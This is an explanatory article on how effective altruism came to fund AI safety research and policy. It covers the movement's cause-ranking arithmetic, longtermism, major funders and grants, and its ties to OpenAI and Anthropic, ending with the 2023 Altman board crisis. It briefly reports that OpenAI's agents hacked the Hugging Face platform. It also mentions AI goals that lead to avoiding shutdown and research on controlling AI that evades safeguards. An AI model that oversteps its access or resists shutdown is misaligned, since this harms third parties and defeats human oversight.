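# Effective Altruism and AI Safety Policy: Money, Advocacy and Criticism

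## What is effective altruism, and why did it turn to AI?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how time and money can do the most good, counting everyone's interests equally. It began in the late 2000s, when a few philosophers and former finance workers set out to make donations do more for the world's poor. Its donors and members later paid for much of the early research and policy work on AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. They now fund or staff many of the groups that press governments to regulate advanced AI. In 2026, officials in the Trump administration attacked the movement by name.

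### From a drowning child to three causes

Accounts of effective altruism usually start with *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), a philosophy paper Peter Singer wrote when nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. Singer argued that if people can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. Most readers accept his example that someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. Singer then pointed out that the principle applies no matter how far away the child is or how many other people could help. On this view, giving to famine relief is a duty, though most people see it as generosity. Singer also compared spending on different causes, as the movement later did habitually. Britain had given £14.75 million for the refugees, while its share of Concorde's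 development costs had already passed £275 million.

That left the question of which charity should get the money. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit their jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do per dollar. Charity ratings at the time mostly looked at overheads and executive pay, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman told AFP in an explainer that The Standard ran in October 2026. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income.

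A sister group, 80,000 Hours, applied the same reasoning to careers. Some early followers took well-paid jobs to give more away, among them Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency magnate now in prison for fraud. In 2011 Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours set up an umbrella organisation and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. The whole movement became known as effective altruism.

In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, MacAskill told Mounk that the basic idea is hard to object to, and that the real disagreements are about which causes, charities and careers follow from it. He also distinguishes effective altruism from utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. But both involve adding up benefits impartially, and this has led the movement to causes far removed from malaria. The sum includes the suffering of animals,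 if they can suffer, and deaths in a disaster that may never happen. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who supports the movement, told AFP that its three big causes are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, and called the last the most controversial.

### How the movement ranks causes

Choosing between two malaria charities is hard enough. Choosing between malaria and factory farming needs a common scale, and the movement's standard one came from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker (now called Coefficient Giving) that mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the quantified version. It has three factors:

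- Scale: how much better the world would be if the whole problem went away.
- Neglectedness: how little money and effort already goes into it. Early donors take the best opportunities, so an extra dollar usually does more where few have spent.
- Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability: what share of the problem a doubling of effort would solve.

Multiplied together, they give the quantity a donor wants:

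good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

80,000 Hours scores each problem on its scale, neglectedness and solvability, then adds up the scores. Because problems differ so widely, it uses a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. To illustrate neglectedness, it compares about $300 billion of yearly spending on global health with under $100 million on work to address factory farming, a difference of more than a thousandfold. High scores on two factors can be offset by a low score on the third. Ageing, for example, causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes work on preventing it, but many scientists think the problem is very hard to solve.

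80,000 Hours calls the resulting figures extremely approximate and warns that anyone can make a problem look more pressing by defining it narrowly. Where progress needs new inventions, the tractability score is usually a judgement call. The scale score also depends on values, and 80,000 Hours bases it on the effect on future generations. In 2016, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the group rated work on risks from AI more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries. Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours were not independent checks on each other, since a footnote in 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?* names Open Philanthropy as the group's largest donor.

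### Bednets against catastrophe

GiveWell's estimate for bednets is a good example of one based on evidence. GiveWell (2021) traced what $4,500 bought in Guinea. The money paid for 1,001 nets, of which people would use about 795, covering 1,431 people. Around 12 of those people would ordinarily die each year. Studies of nets imply that this drops to about 11.4, or 1.3 deaths averted over the 2.1 years that nets give protection. GiveWell then reduced the result to 1.0, because its donations lead other funders to move some of their money elsewhere. Costs have since risen. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts nets at $5,500 per life saved in 2022–24, and preventive malaria medicine at $4,000. Giving What We Can's *We should've done it in 1955* gives a rounded average of $5,000 for the two.

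At $5,000 a life, $1 million spent on bed nets saves 200 lives. The donor could instead give the million to a group trying to prevent a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people alive. The disaster may never come, so the comparison has to use expected value, which here means the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability. If the gift cuts the chance of disaster by one in 10 million, it saves 800 expected lives, four times as many as the nets. If it cuts the chance by only one in a billion, it saves 8, far fewer than the nets. The two gifts are equal when the reduction is one in 40 million, which is 200 divided by 8 billion.

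Nobody can measure a number like that. Researchers can compare villages with nets to villages without them, but they have no second world to compare with ours, and a change of one in 40 million in our world's prospects would not show up in any data. The two guesses above differ by a factor of 100, which is not much for a guess of this kind, yet they lead to opposite answers.

The same arithmetic gives some guidance at larger sums. A contributor to the online thread *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* calculated that cutting existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) by one percentage point would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities at any price under $234 billion, even with no weight on future generations. At $5,000 per life saved and a population of 8 billion, the threshold is $400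 billion. People who agree on every moral premise can still disagree completely about where to give, because they estimate the risk differently. Someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, and that a few billion dollars could halve it, will find the case for spending that money overwhelming. Someone who puts the danger at one in a million should pay no more than $40 million to remove it altogether.

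### Longtermism

Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future, including people not yet born, is a leading moral priority. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger claim that the most important feature of people's actions today is their effect on the far future. Their argument relies on how many people may live in the future. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, it has more than 200,000 years left, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

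The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already drawn the practical conclusion in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He imagined a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, which comes to about 10^16 lives. With that many lives at stake, the $1 million gift would match bednets if it cut the chance of extinction by one in 50 trillion, rather than one in 40 million, so almost any serious attempt to prevent extinction looks better than bednets.

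How much work the future people do in these sums is easy to miss. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $250 billion spent on preventing pandemics would lower the chance of extinction within a century by about one in 2.2 million. With 10^24 future people in expectation, that saves some 200 million lives per $100. Count only the 8 billion alive today, and the same cut saves about 3,600 expected lives at nearly $70 million each, thousands of times the price of a life saved with nets. (The spending would also prevent deaths in lesser pandemics, which this sum leaves out.)

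One of the sharper objections came from inside the same Oxford institute. Bostrom's calculation treats a small cut in risk as a small chance of securing the entire billion-year future. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that humanity would also have to survive every century after this one. Even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. If later centuries are anything like as dangerous, the expected future is short, and averting one catastrophe preserves much less of it. Longtermists can answer that the risk will soon drop to a permanently low level. Thorstad grants that this would restore the large expected values, though it is itself a forecast about the very distant future. Greaves and MacAskill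 concede that their case may depend on taking very small probabilities at face value.

### The rationalists and superintelligence

Longtermism explains why extinction would matter so much, but the movement got the idea that AI was the likely cause largely from the rationalist community, an online and Bay Area circle that formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky.

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to speed up the development of AI. He came to fear the technology, and by 2005 the institute was working on its dangers. In a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, Yudkowsky argued that a system able to improve its own design might pass human ability quickly, leaving little time to correct mistakes. Becoming more capable would not give it human values, he argued, and engineers did not know how to specify those values. He thought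 such a system could destroy people without hating them, by putting the resources that keep them alive to another use. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument a more academic form and a far larger audience. It added that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, close to the philosophers who had started Giving What We Can, and the two groups read the same blogs and went to the same conferences. AI risk clearly appealed to people who already ranked causes by scale and neglectedness, because they saw it as a threat with the worst possible outcome and hardly anyone was working on it. Its tractability was in doubt because the AI systems in question did not yet exist.

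Events have since strengthened some of the premises. The Economist, in an editorial that ran in Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, credits effective altruists with repeatedly predicting AI's rapid progress and says that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios described on their blogs years ago. It also says that nobody can reliably make calculations that extend so far into the future. Both points seem right. Accurate forecasts of AI capabilities make the danger more credible, but they don't establish the probability of extinction, let alone how much a given grant reduces it.

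Many supporters of effective altruism did not shift their focus to AI. Olvera (2026), who went to her first EA conference in 2017, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many members, even among those who work on AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone. That is one participant's impression, but other causes do still receive substantial funding. GiveWell directed about $427 million to global health and development in 2025, and predicts in its *Metrics Report 2025* that the 2026 total will approach or exceed $1 billion. A person can also reject longtermism and still worry about AI for the sake of people alive now.

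### Four kinds of tie

The movement has no leader or spokesperson, as AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes, so it is often unclear who belongs to it. "EA-linked" can mean that a person describes themselves as an effective altruist, takes money from the movement's funders, once worked for one of its organisations, or shares some of its ideas, and people often fit some of these descriptions but not others.

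Olvera points out that Open Philanthropy was also the first big funder of the campaign to build more housing in American cities, so a housing activist may have received its money and have no opinion about superintelligence. Elon Musk called a book of MacAskill's "a close match for my philosophy" but has not joined the movement, and Bloomberg News saw few obvious signs of effective altruism in his 2021 donations. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of the movement. But Karnofsky was once Amodei's roommate, is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic, and now works at the company. Friendship and marriage are good evidence that people talk to each other, but they are poor evidence of what Amodei believes and no evidence that anyone gives him instructions.

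Money is usually the strongest evidence of the four, because a funder can stop paying. But a grant does not show that the funder chose the grantee's position, since funders tend to look for people who already agree with them. A past job is weaker evidence, because people leave jobs over disagreements. Denying that one is an effective altruist doesn't settle much either, because someone can drop the label and keep the ideas and the money. Critics who allege secret coordination therefore need evidence of it, and those who allege financial dependence need figures.

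### What US groups may legally do

American law sorts the organisations in this field by what they may do about legislation and elections.

| Legal form | Lobbying | Elections | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Limited | May not support or oppose candidates | Can deduct gifts from their taxes |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Unlimited, if it serves the group's social-welfare purpose | Some, as long as it is not the main activity | No deduction for gifts; names usually stay private |
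| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Unlimited spending, but no gifts to candidates and no coordination with them | May give any amount; the committee must report their names |

Research and public education generally do not count as lobbying, so a charity can publish studies of AI risk and explain them to officials without using up its lobbying allowance. Private foundations face tighter limits because they owe a penalty tax on money they spend on lobbying. Many organisations therefore run both a charity and an advocacy group, with separate accounts. An advocacy group may also give to a super PAC, and the public filing can then list the group without listing its donors.

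## Who pays for AI safety research and policy work?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its main donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given away more than $4 billion across all causes by late 2025, according to Forbes India. They still had about $11 billion in Moskovitz's name and roughly $10 billion more in their private foundation, Good Ventures.

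Tuna compares AI to nuclear power. She told Forbes India that early accidents led the US to regulate the nuclear industry almost out of existence, and that more thoughtful rules at the start could have avoided the accidents and left more room for innovation. She thinks that competition pushes AI companies to move as fast as they can, and that managing the risks takes coordination across companies and countries.

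### What Coefficient Giving spends

The latest totals come from Coefficient Giving's September 2026 update, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. These figures are for money promised in a given year, which grantees may receive over several years.

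AI has also become a larger share of Coefficient's funding. In 2025 it received about a third of the just over $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all causes, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). In 2026 it may receive about half, since *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) puts the year's likely total at $2 billion. Funding for global health has not fallen as a result, and in July 2026 Coefficient raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion.

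Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) calls for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives on problems that nobody has taken responsibility for. Coefficient wants them to start soon because its staff think AI systems powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. The staff also expect many new donors and want organisations ready to use the money. Coefficient thinks many people now working at frontier AI companies could do more good by starting such projects, and it says its main limit is staff time.

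### Why outside tallies differ

Earlier figures come mostly from outsiders who added up public records. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, collects several of these estimates. The table shows them beside Coefficient's own totals.

| Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9 million | All AI safety spending worldwide |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Spending by effective altruists |
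| 2023 | About $46 million | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, outside tally |
| 2024 | About $64 million | The same, outside tally |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient's own total, including security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient's own total |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Coefficient's own forecast |

The two figures for 2024 differ by more than $100 million. The lower one, credited to McAleese, is based on a narrower definition of AI safety as research to reduce extreme risks from advanced AI. That definition can exclude training courses and computer security. Counting only technical research grants gives an even lower figure for 2024, about $28 million.

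The tallies also omit grants that Coefficient does not publish. Annual totals can mislead too. An $11 million grant to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021, for example, covered five years, so counting it all in 2021 overstates that year's funding and understates the next four. A grant that staff approve in December may not appear in the public database until the following year.

Outside tallies can also be too high. The public grants from Coefficient's two most relevant funds add up to about $400 million for 2025, more than the $351 million Coefficient itself reports, probably because one of the funds also pays for work on other catastrophes. McAleese's figure of $336 million for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants up to 2024 is best read as a rough minimum based on a narrow definition.

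These figures don't show how much money goes to policy. Coefficient says its totals cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. It also funds AI policy work, and recently hired Caleb Watney to lead that work in Washington, but the September update gives no separate figure for it.

### From first conversation to renewal

Epoch AI, which publishes data on how fast AI is advancing, started in 2022. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave it $6.9 million in general support, which it could spend as it saw fit.

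Groups can apply for such grants, but Coefficient finds most of its grantees through its own research. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes how grantmakers sometimes devise a proposal themselves and then look for someone to carry it out. One grantmaker, the primary investigator, examines the plan and recommends a sum. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person. Good Ventures or another donor then provides the money.

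When Epoch's funding came up for renewal in 2026, two grantmakers, Catherine Brewer and Luke Muehlhauser, recommended $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving says this is more than double its support over the previous four years. The annual average rises from less than $8.5 million to almost $23 million, and Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists citations of Epoch's work by major newspapers, the British government and the International AI Safety Report as evidence of Epoch's value. These citations are decent evidence of influence. It is much harder to check whether better public data makes a catastrophe less likely, and funders must decide whether to renew grants before they know.

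Decisions have become quicker. Coefficient approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, set up an institute 12 days after their first conversation. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Some of its larger and better-known AI grants are:

| Recipient | Purpose | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving | A new organisation for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend | $160 million, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant |
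| Redwood Research | Keeping AI systems under control even if they try to get around safeguards | $36 million in November 2025, then over $70 million for two more years |
| Epoch AI | Public data on AI progress and its economics | $68 million over three years |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Data and analysis on AI, chips and governance for policymakers | $55 million over five years, from 2019 |
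| Tsimerman's institute | Bringing leading mathematicians into AI safety | $10 million to start |
| FAR.AI | General support for a safety research group | $460,000 in 2023 |

Funders don't renew every grant. Open Philanthropy gave FABRIC, which runs summer camps for talented teenagers, an "exit grant" of $582,000, enough for about a year. An exit grant gives staff time to find another funder or close down in an orderly way.

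### The other philanthropic funders

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. McAleese found that the fund gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, compared with Open Philanthropy's $46 million. The fund gave around $35 million in 2025 and planned to give $20–40 million in 2026, but Coefficient now gives far more. Tallinn supports restricting AI more openly than many donors do. His priorities include speed limits on development, liability laws and off-switches.

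The fund asks a panel of recommenders to judge applications. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has served on it three times. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), he recalls that he struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but that by 2025 many good ones were starting to need more money than the fund could give. He also admits that he lacked time to investigate all the promising applications seriously and relied heavily on rules of thumb.

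The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and grantmaking group, received the largest single gift. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021. At that valuation, the gift was about twice what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety up to 2024. But the institute holds it as a reserve to spend over many years, and the value of such a gift depends on the price at which the recipient can sell the coins. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and Tuna and Moskovitz gave it $1 million at around the same time.

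The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has a median grant of $25,000, compared with $257,000 for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* describes its role as backing early-stage researchers outside major institutions and people changing careers. One $40,680 grant, for example, paid for nine months of tuition for a Stanford master's student. The fund gave about $4.3 million to AI safety in 2023. It is only partly independent of Open Philanthropy, which provided about 40 percent of its money in 2022.

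Longview Philanthropy mostly advises other rich donors on where to give. It directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than double the 2024 amount, and the totals on its website rose by about $177 million in the first half of 2026. The FTX Future Fund was also a large donor for a few months in 2022, giving about $32 million to AI safety before its parent company collapsed.

### Governments, companies and the OpenAI Foundation

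Some government budgets are now larger than philanthropic budgets were a few years ago. In April 2023, Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute, well over twice what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year. Much of that money pays for work inside government, so it does little for independent groups. In the US, the National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, $5 million of which came from Open Philanthropy.

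Companies do not publish what they spend on safety. McAleese estimated it for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, by multiplying the likely size of each safety team by the median salary and doubling the result to cover overheads. That gave about $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. Anthropic had only 164 employees at the time, so spending must be far higher now. The estimate also leaves out most of the computing power that the teams use, which may cost more than the people.

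The OpenAI Foundation could eventually outspend every other funder in this section. The nonprofit received 26 percent of OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025, a stake that Observer valued at about $130 billion in March 2026. Giving away 1 percent of that each year would be $1.3 billion, more than Coefficient's whole AI safety budget. The foundation has pledged $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", and planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026.

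Little of it has gone to AI safety so far. The foundation gave away only $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley. The following year it gave $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits. Its AI resilience programme covers model safety, young people's use of AI and preparation for natural epidemics, so comparing the whole programme with Coefficient's safety grants would overstate the foundation's spending on safety. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient to run the foundation's work on diseases.

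### How much depends on one funder

Here is roughly what the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and may give in 2026. Several of the 2026 figures are projections from half a year's giving or from announced plans.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
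| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | None | $250 million |
| Smaller funds together | $20 million | $40 million |

On these figures, Coefficient provided about 70 percent of the money in 2025. Its share falls to about 56 percent in 2026, or 65 percent excluding the OpenAI Foundation, even though its budget nearly triples.

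Both shares may be too high. Coefficient Giving estimated that donors gave $9–15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies an AI total of $450–750 million for 2024, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be 22 to 37 percent. Rounding can't explain a gap this large. The table leaves out the Future of Life Institute and many individual donors, and the $168 million may leave out Coefficient's own policy grants. Coefficient probably pays for more than half of the work done by independent technical safety groups, but its share of policy funding is unknown.

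Coefficient describes its share of the funding as concentrated and wants other donors to correct its blind spots. One was technical safety research, where it admits it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI had made the work more valuable. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker on technical safety there, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers, due partly to difficulty hiring them, had held the work back for a year or two. He added that searches for missed opportunities had turned up surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

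Concentrated funding also affects organisations that might otherwise scrutinise the funder. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* examines the movement's money and discloses that Coefficient is the publication's main funder. 80,000 Hours relies largely on grants, as do most of the organisations on its job board. Journalists funded by Coefficient can still criticise it, but most people in the field have something to lose by doing so.

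Many grantees try to limit their dependence on Good Ventures by taking less than half of their money from it. A group that wants an even split can accept another dollar from Good Ventures for every dollar it raises elsewhere. This makes new donors unusually valuable, and a group with no other donors has to stay small even when Good Ventures would pay for more. This is one reason Coefficient tells other donors that it can find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the next AI safety grant Good Ventures would make. Coefficient has an interest in attracting donors, but in making this claim it also admits that its main funder leaves good projects unfunded.

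### The 2024 withdrawal

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas that Open Philanthropy's staff had supported, including research on whether AI systems could have morally important experiences, work on wild animals and invertebrates, and parts of the rationalist community. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz said that unusual grants took his attention and energy as well as his money, that they affected the reputation of everything else he funded, and that he wanted his giving to reflect his own values and not only his advisers' calculations.

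A donor is entitled to make that choice, and staff who disagree can take the projects to other donors. But hardly any other donors of that size existed. An organisation could do good work, satisfy its grantmaker and still lose its funding because of how the donor felt about its field.

Some conservative groups working on AI policy had a similar problem. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving cited them as promising grantees that might not suit Good Ventures. It also pointed out that right-of-center groups do better with recognisably right-of-center funders, and groups in Europe with European ones. Money from a donor whom officials distrust can do a policy group more harm than good, which is rarely a concern for a charity that distributes bednets.

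Other donors can fill some of these gaps. The Center for AI Safety received $4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and later operated without its funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $1.1 million to the center and $1.6 million to its political arm. The break with the rationalists was also incomplete. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding Lightcone Commons, a grant programme announced by Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong.

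Coefficient has also been trying to depend less on the couple who founded Good Ventures. By early 2025 Good Ventures was approaching the rate of spending they had planned, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025). Other donors provided over $200 million of the $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025, more than double the year before. But much of the other donors' money went to two funds unrelated to AI safety, one for reducing lead poisoning and one for economic growth.

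### Would anyone else have paid?

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, was sceptical of AI risk when he joined, but now thinks the early grants have proved worthwhile. His main example is Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He argued that companies should not be left to regulate themselves, and that the government institutes that could check on them have struggled to keep their staff.

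Berger has an interest in believing this, but the early figures support him. If the whole world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017, a funder willing to spend tens of millions was not displacing many others. One result of the funding is MATS, a programme that trains researchers to work on AI safety and whose forerunner Open Philanthropy backed in 2019. Berger wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that over 80 percent of MATS's hundreds of graduates have gone on to work in AI safety and security. Some would have done so anyway, since applicants already want to work in the field.

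The argument is weaker now for research that AI companies find useful, because they can easily afford it. It is still strong for work that companies have little reason to fund, such as investigating their failures or campaigning for laws that would restrict them.

Berger also argues more broadly that philanthropy is the right source of money for causes that have a strong ethical argument but neither a majority of voters nor paying customers. Malaria patients abroad and farmed animals fit that description well, because they cannot vote in American elections. AI laws are a harder case because they apply to the voters themselves, who can reasonably ask why a donor's judgement of the risk should count for so much more than theirs.

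### The $40 billion projection

In September 2026 Berger told Smith that AI fortunes could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but less than a tenth of all US giving. The estimate builds on work by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected the stock listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to produce some $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spend 10 percent of that each year, they will give $37 billion annually.

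Few rich donors have ever spent that fast. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* quotes Nick Allardice of the charity GiveDirectly, who says the very rich usually give away about 1.2 percent of their assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield $4.4 billion a year, about an eighth of the projection. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 percent a year, which would be $18.5 billion, but donors can also use accounts with no minimum payout.

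These sums cover all causes, not only AI safety. If a tenth of the money went to AI safety, the field would gain between $440 million and $3.7 billion a year. The low end would be a modest addition, since Coefficient alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, but the high end would transform the field.

One of the two listings has now happened, with Anthropic raising a record $81.3 billion and beginning to trade on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on the first day, 17 percent above the offer price. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the seven co-founders' combined stake at nearly $150 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to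 give away 80 percent of their wealth, and 80 percent of that stake would be close to $120 billion, or about a third of Ransohoff's total.

OpenAI has delayed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), the company has also cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it expected. It is still seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake would be worth about $325 billion, if new investors did not dilute it.

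A listing makes it possible for founders and employees to give, but they usually have to wait months before they can sell their shares, and a pledge to give away most of a fortune can take decades to carry out. The share price may also fall in the meantime. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

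A fall in the value of AI companies could also hurt the existing donors. In Chen (2026), *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, the founder of the funding platform Manifund suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz already have much of their wealth tied up in AI. He asked colleagues how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One reported an estimate of 10 percent from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another thought the loss might not matter much, because a crash would probably mean slower progress in AI and therefore less need for the money. Even so, safety groups that had tripled their staff during the boom would still have salaries to pay.

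## How close are the movement's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic?

Some donors who fund AI safety research also helped launch the companies whose work creates the need for it. The movement's main ties to OpenAI were a grant and some board seats, and most of those ended in 2023. Its ties to Anthropic include early investment, family and friendship, and now a very large amount of money promised to charity.

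### The $30 million grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

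Open Philanthropy said openly that it wanted influence, and that it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the work its money funded. It wanted to be close to one of the few labs that employed top researchers and were trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society, and only OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to qualify. Its staff reasoned that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups working only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to press for alignment research and policy analysis.

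The same page disclosed that two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers. It also disclosed that both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy consulted its technical advisers about the grant to OpenAI. Disclosing these ties was good practice, but it didn't make the advice independent.

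According to the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that OpenAI hardly needed the money, so its real gain was the endorsement of a respected safety funder. He was probably right about the endorsement, since Open Philanthropy itself noted that OpenAI had other large sources of money. But the board seat also carried real power, since Karnofsky was one of only four directors OpenAI listed in early 2018.

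### The removal and return of Sam Altman

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife and brother-in-law co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner joined the board the same year. On 17 November 2023, she and three other directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

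Two of the four had clear ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and her employer, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was one of its larger grantees. Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Adam D'Angelo, who kept his seat, sat on the board of Dustin Moskovitz's software company Asana, but this business tie is little evidence of his philosophy. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had no known role in the movement.

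The press and investors had several reasons to suspect effective altruism. The board would not explain itself, and FTX had collapsed a year earlier. A paper Toner had co-written compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and Altman had complained about it. During the crisis, Toner reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The directors also asked Anthropic about a merger. Vinod Khosla, an OpenAI investor, publicly blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism.

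Later evidence points mostly to a dispute over Altman's honesty. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days, said the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and Altman had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in October 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the memo's material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

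OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to a summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm found a breakdown of trust, not a dispute about product safety or the pace of development, and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI never published the full report. Toner and WilmerHale disagreed about whether the board was right, but both described a loss of trust.

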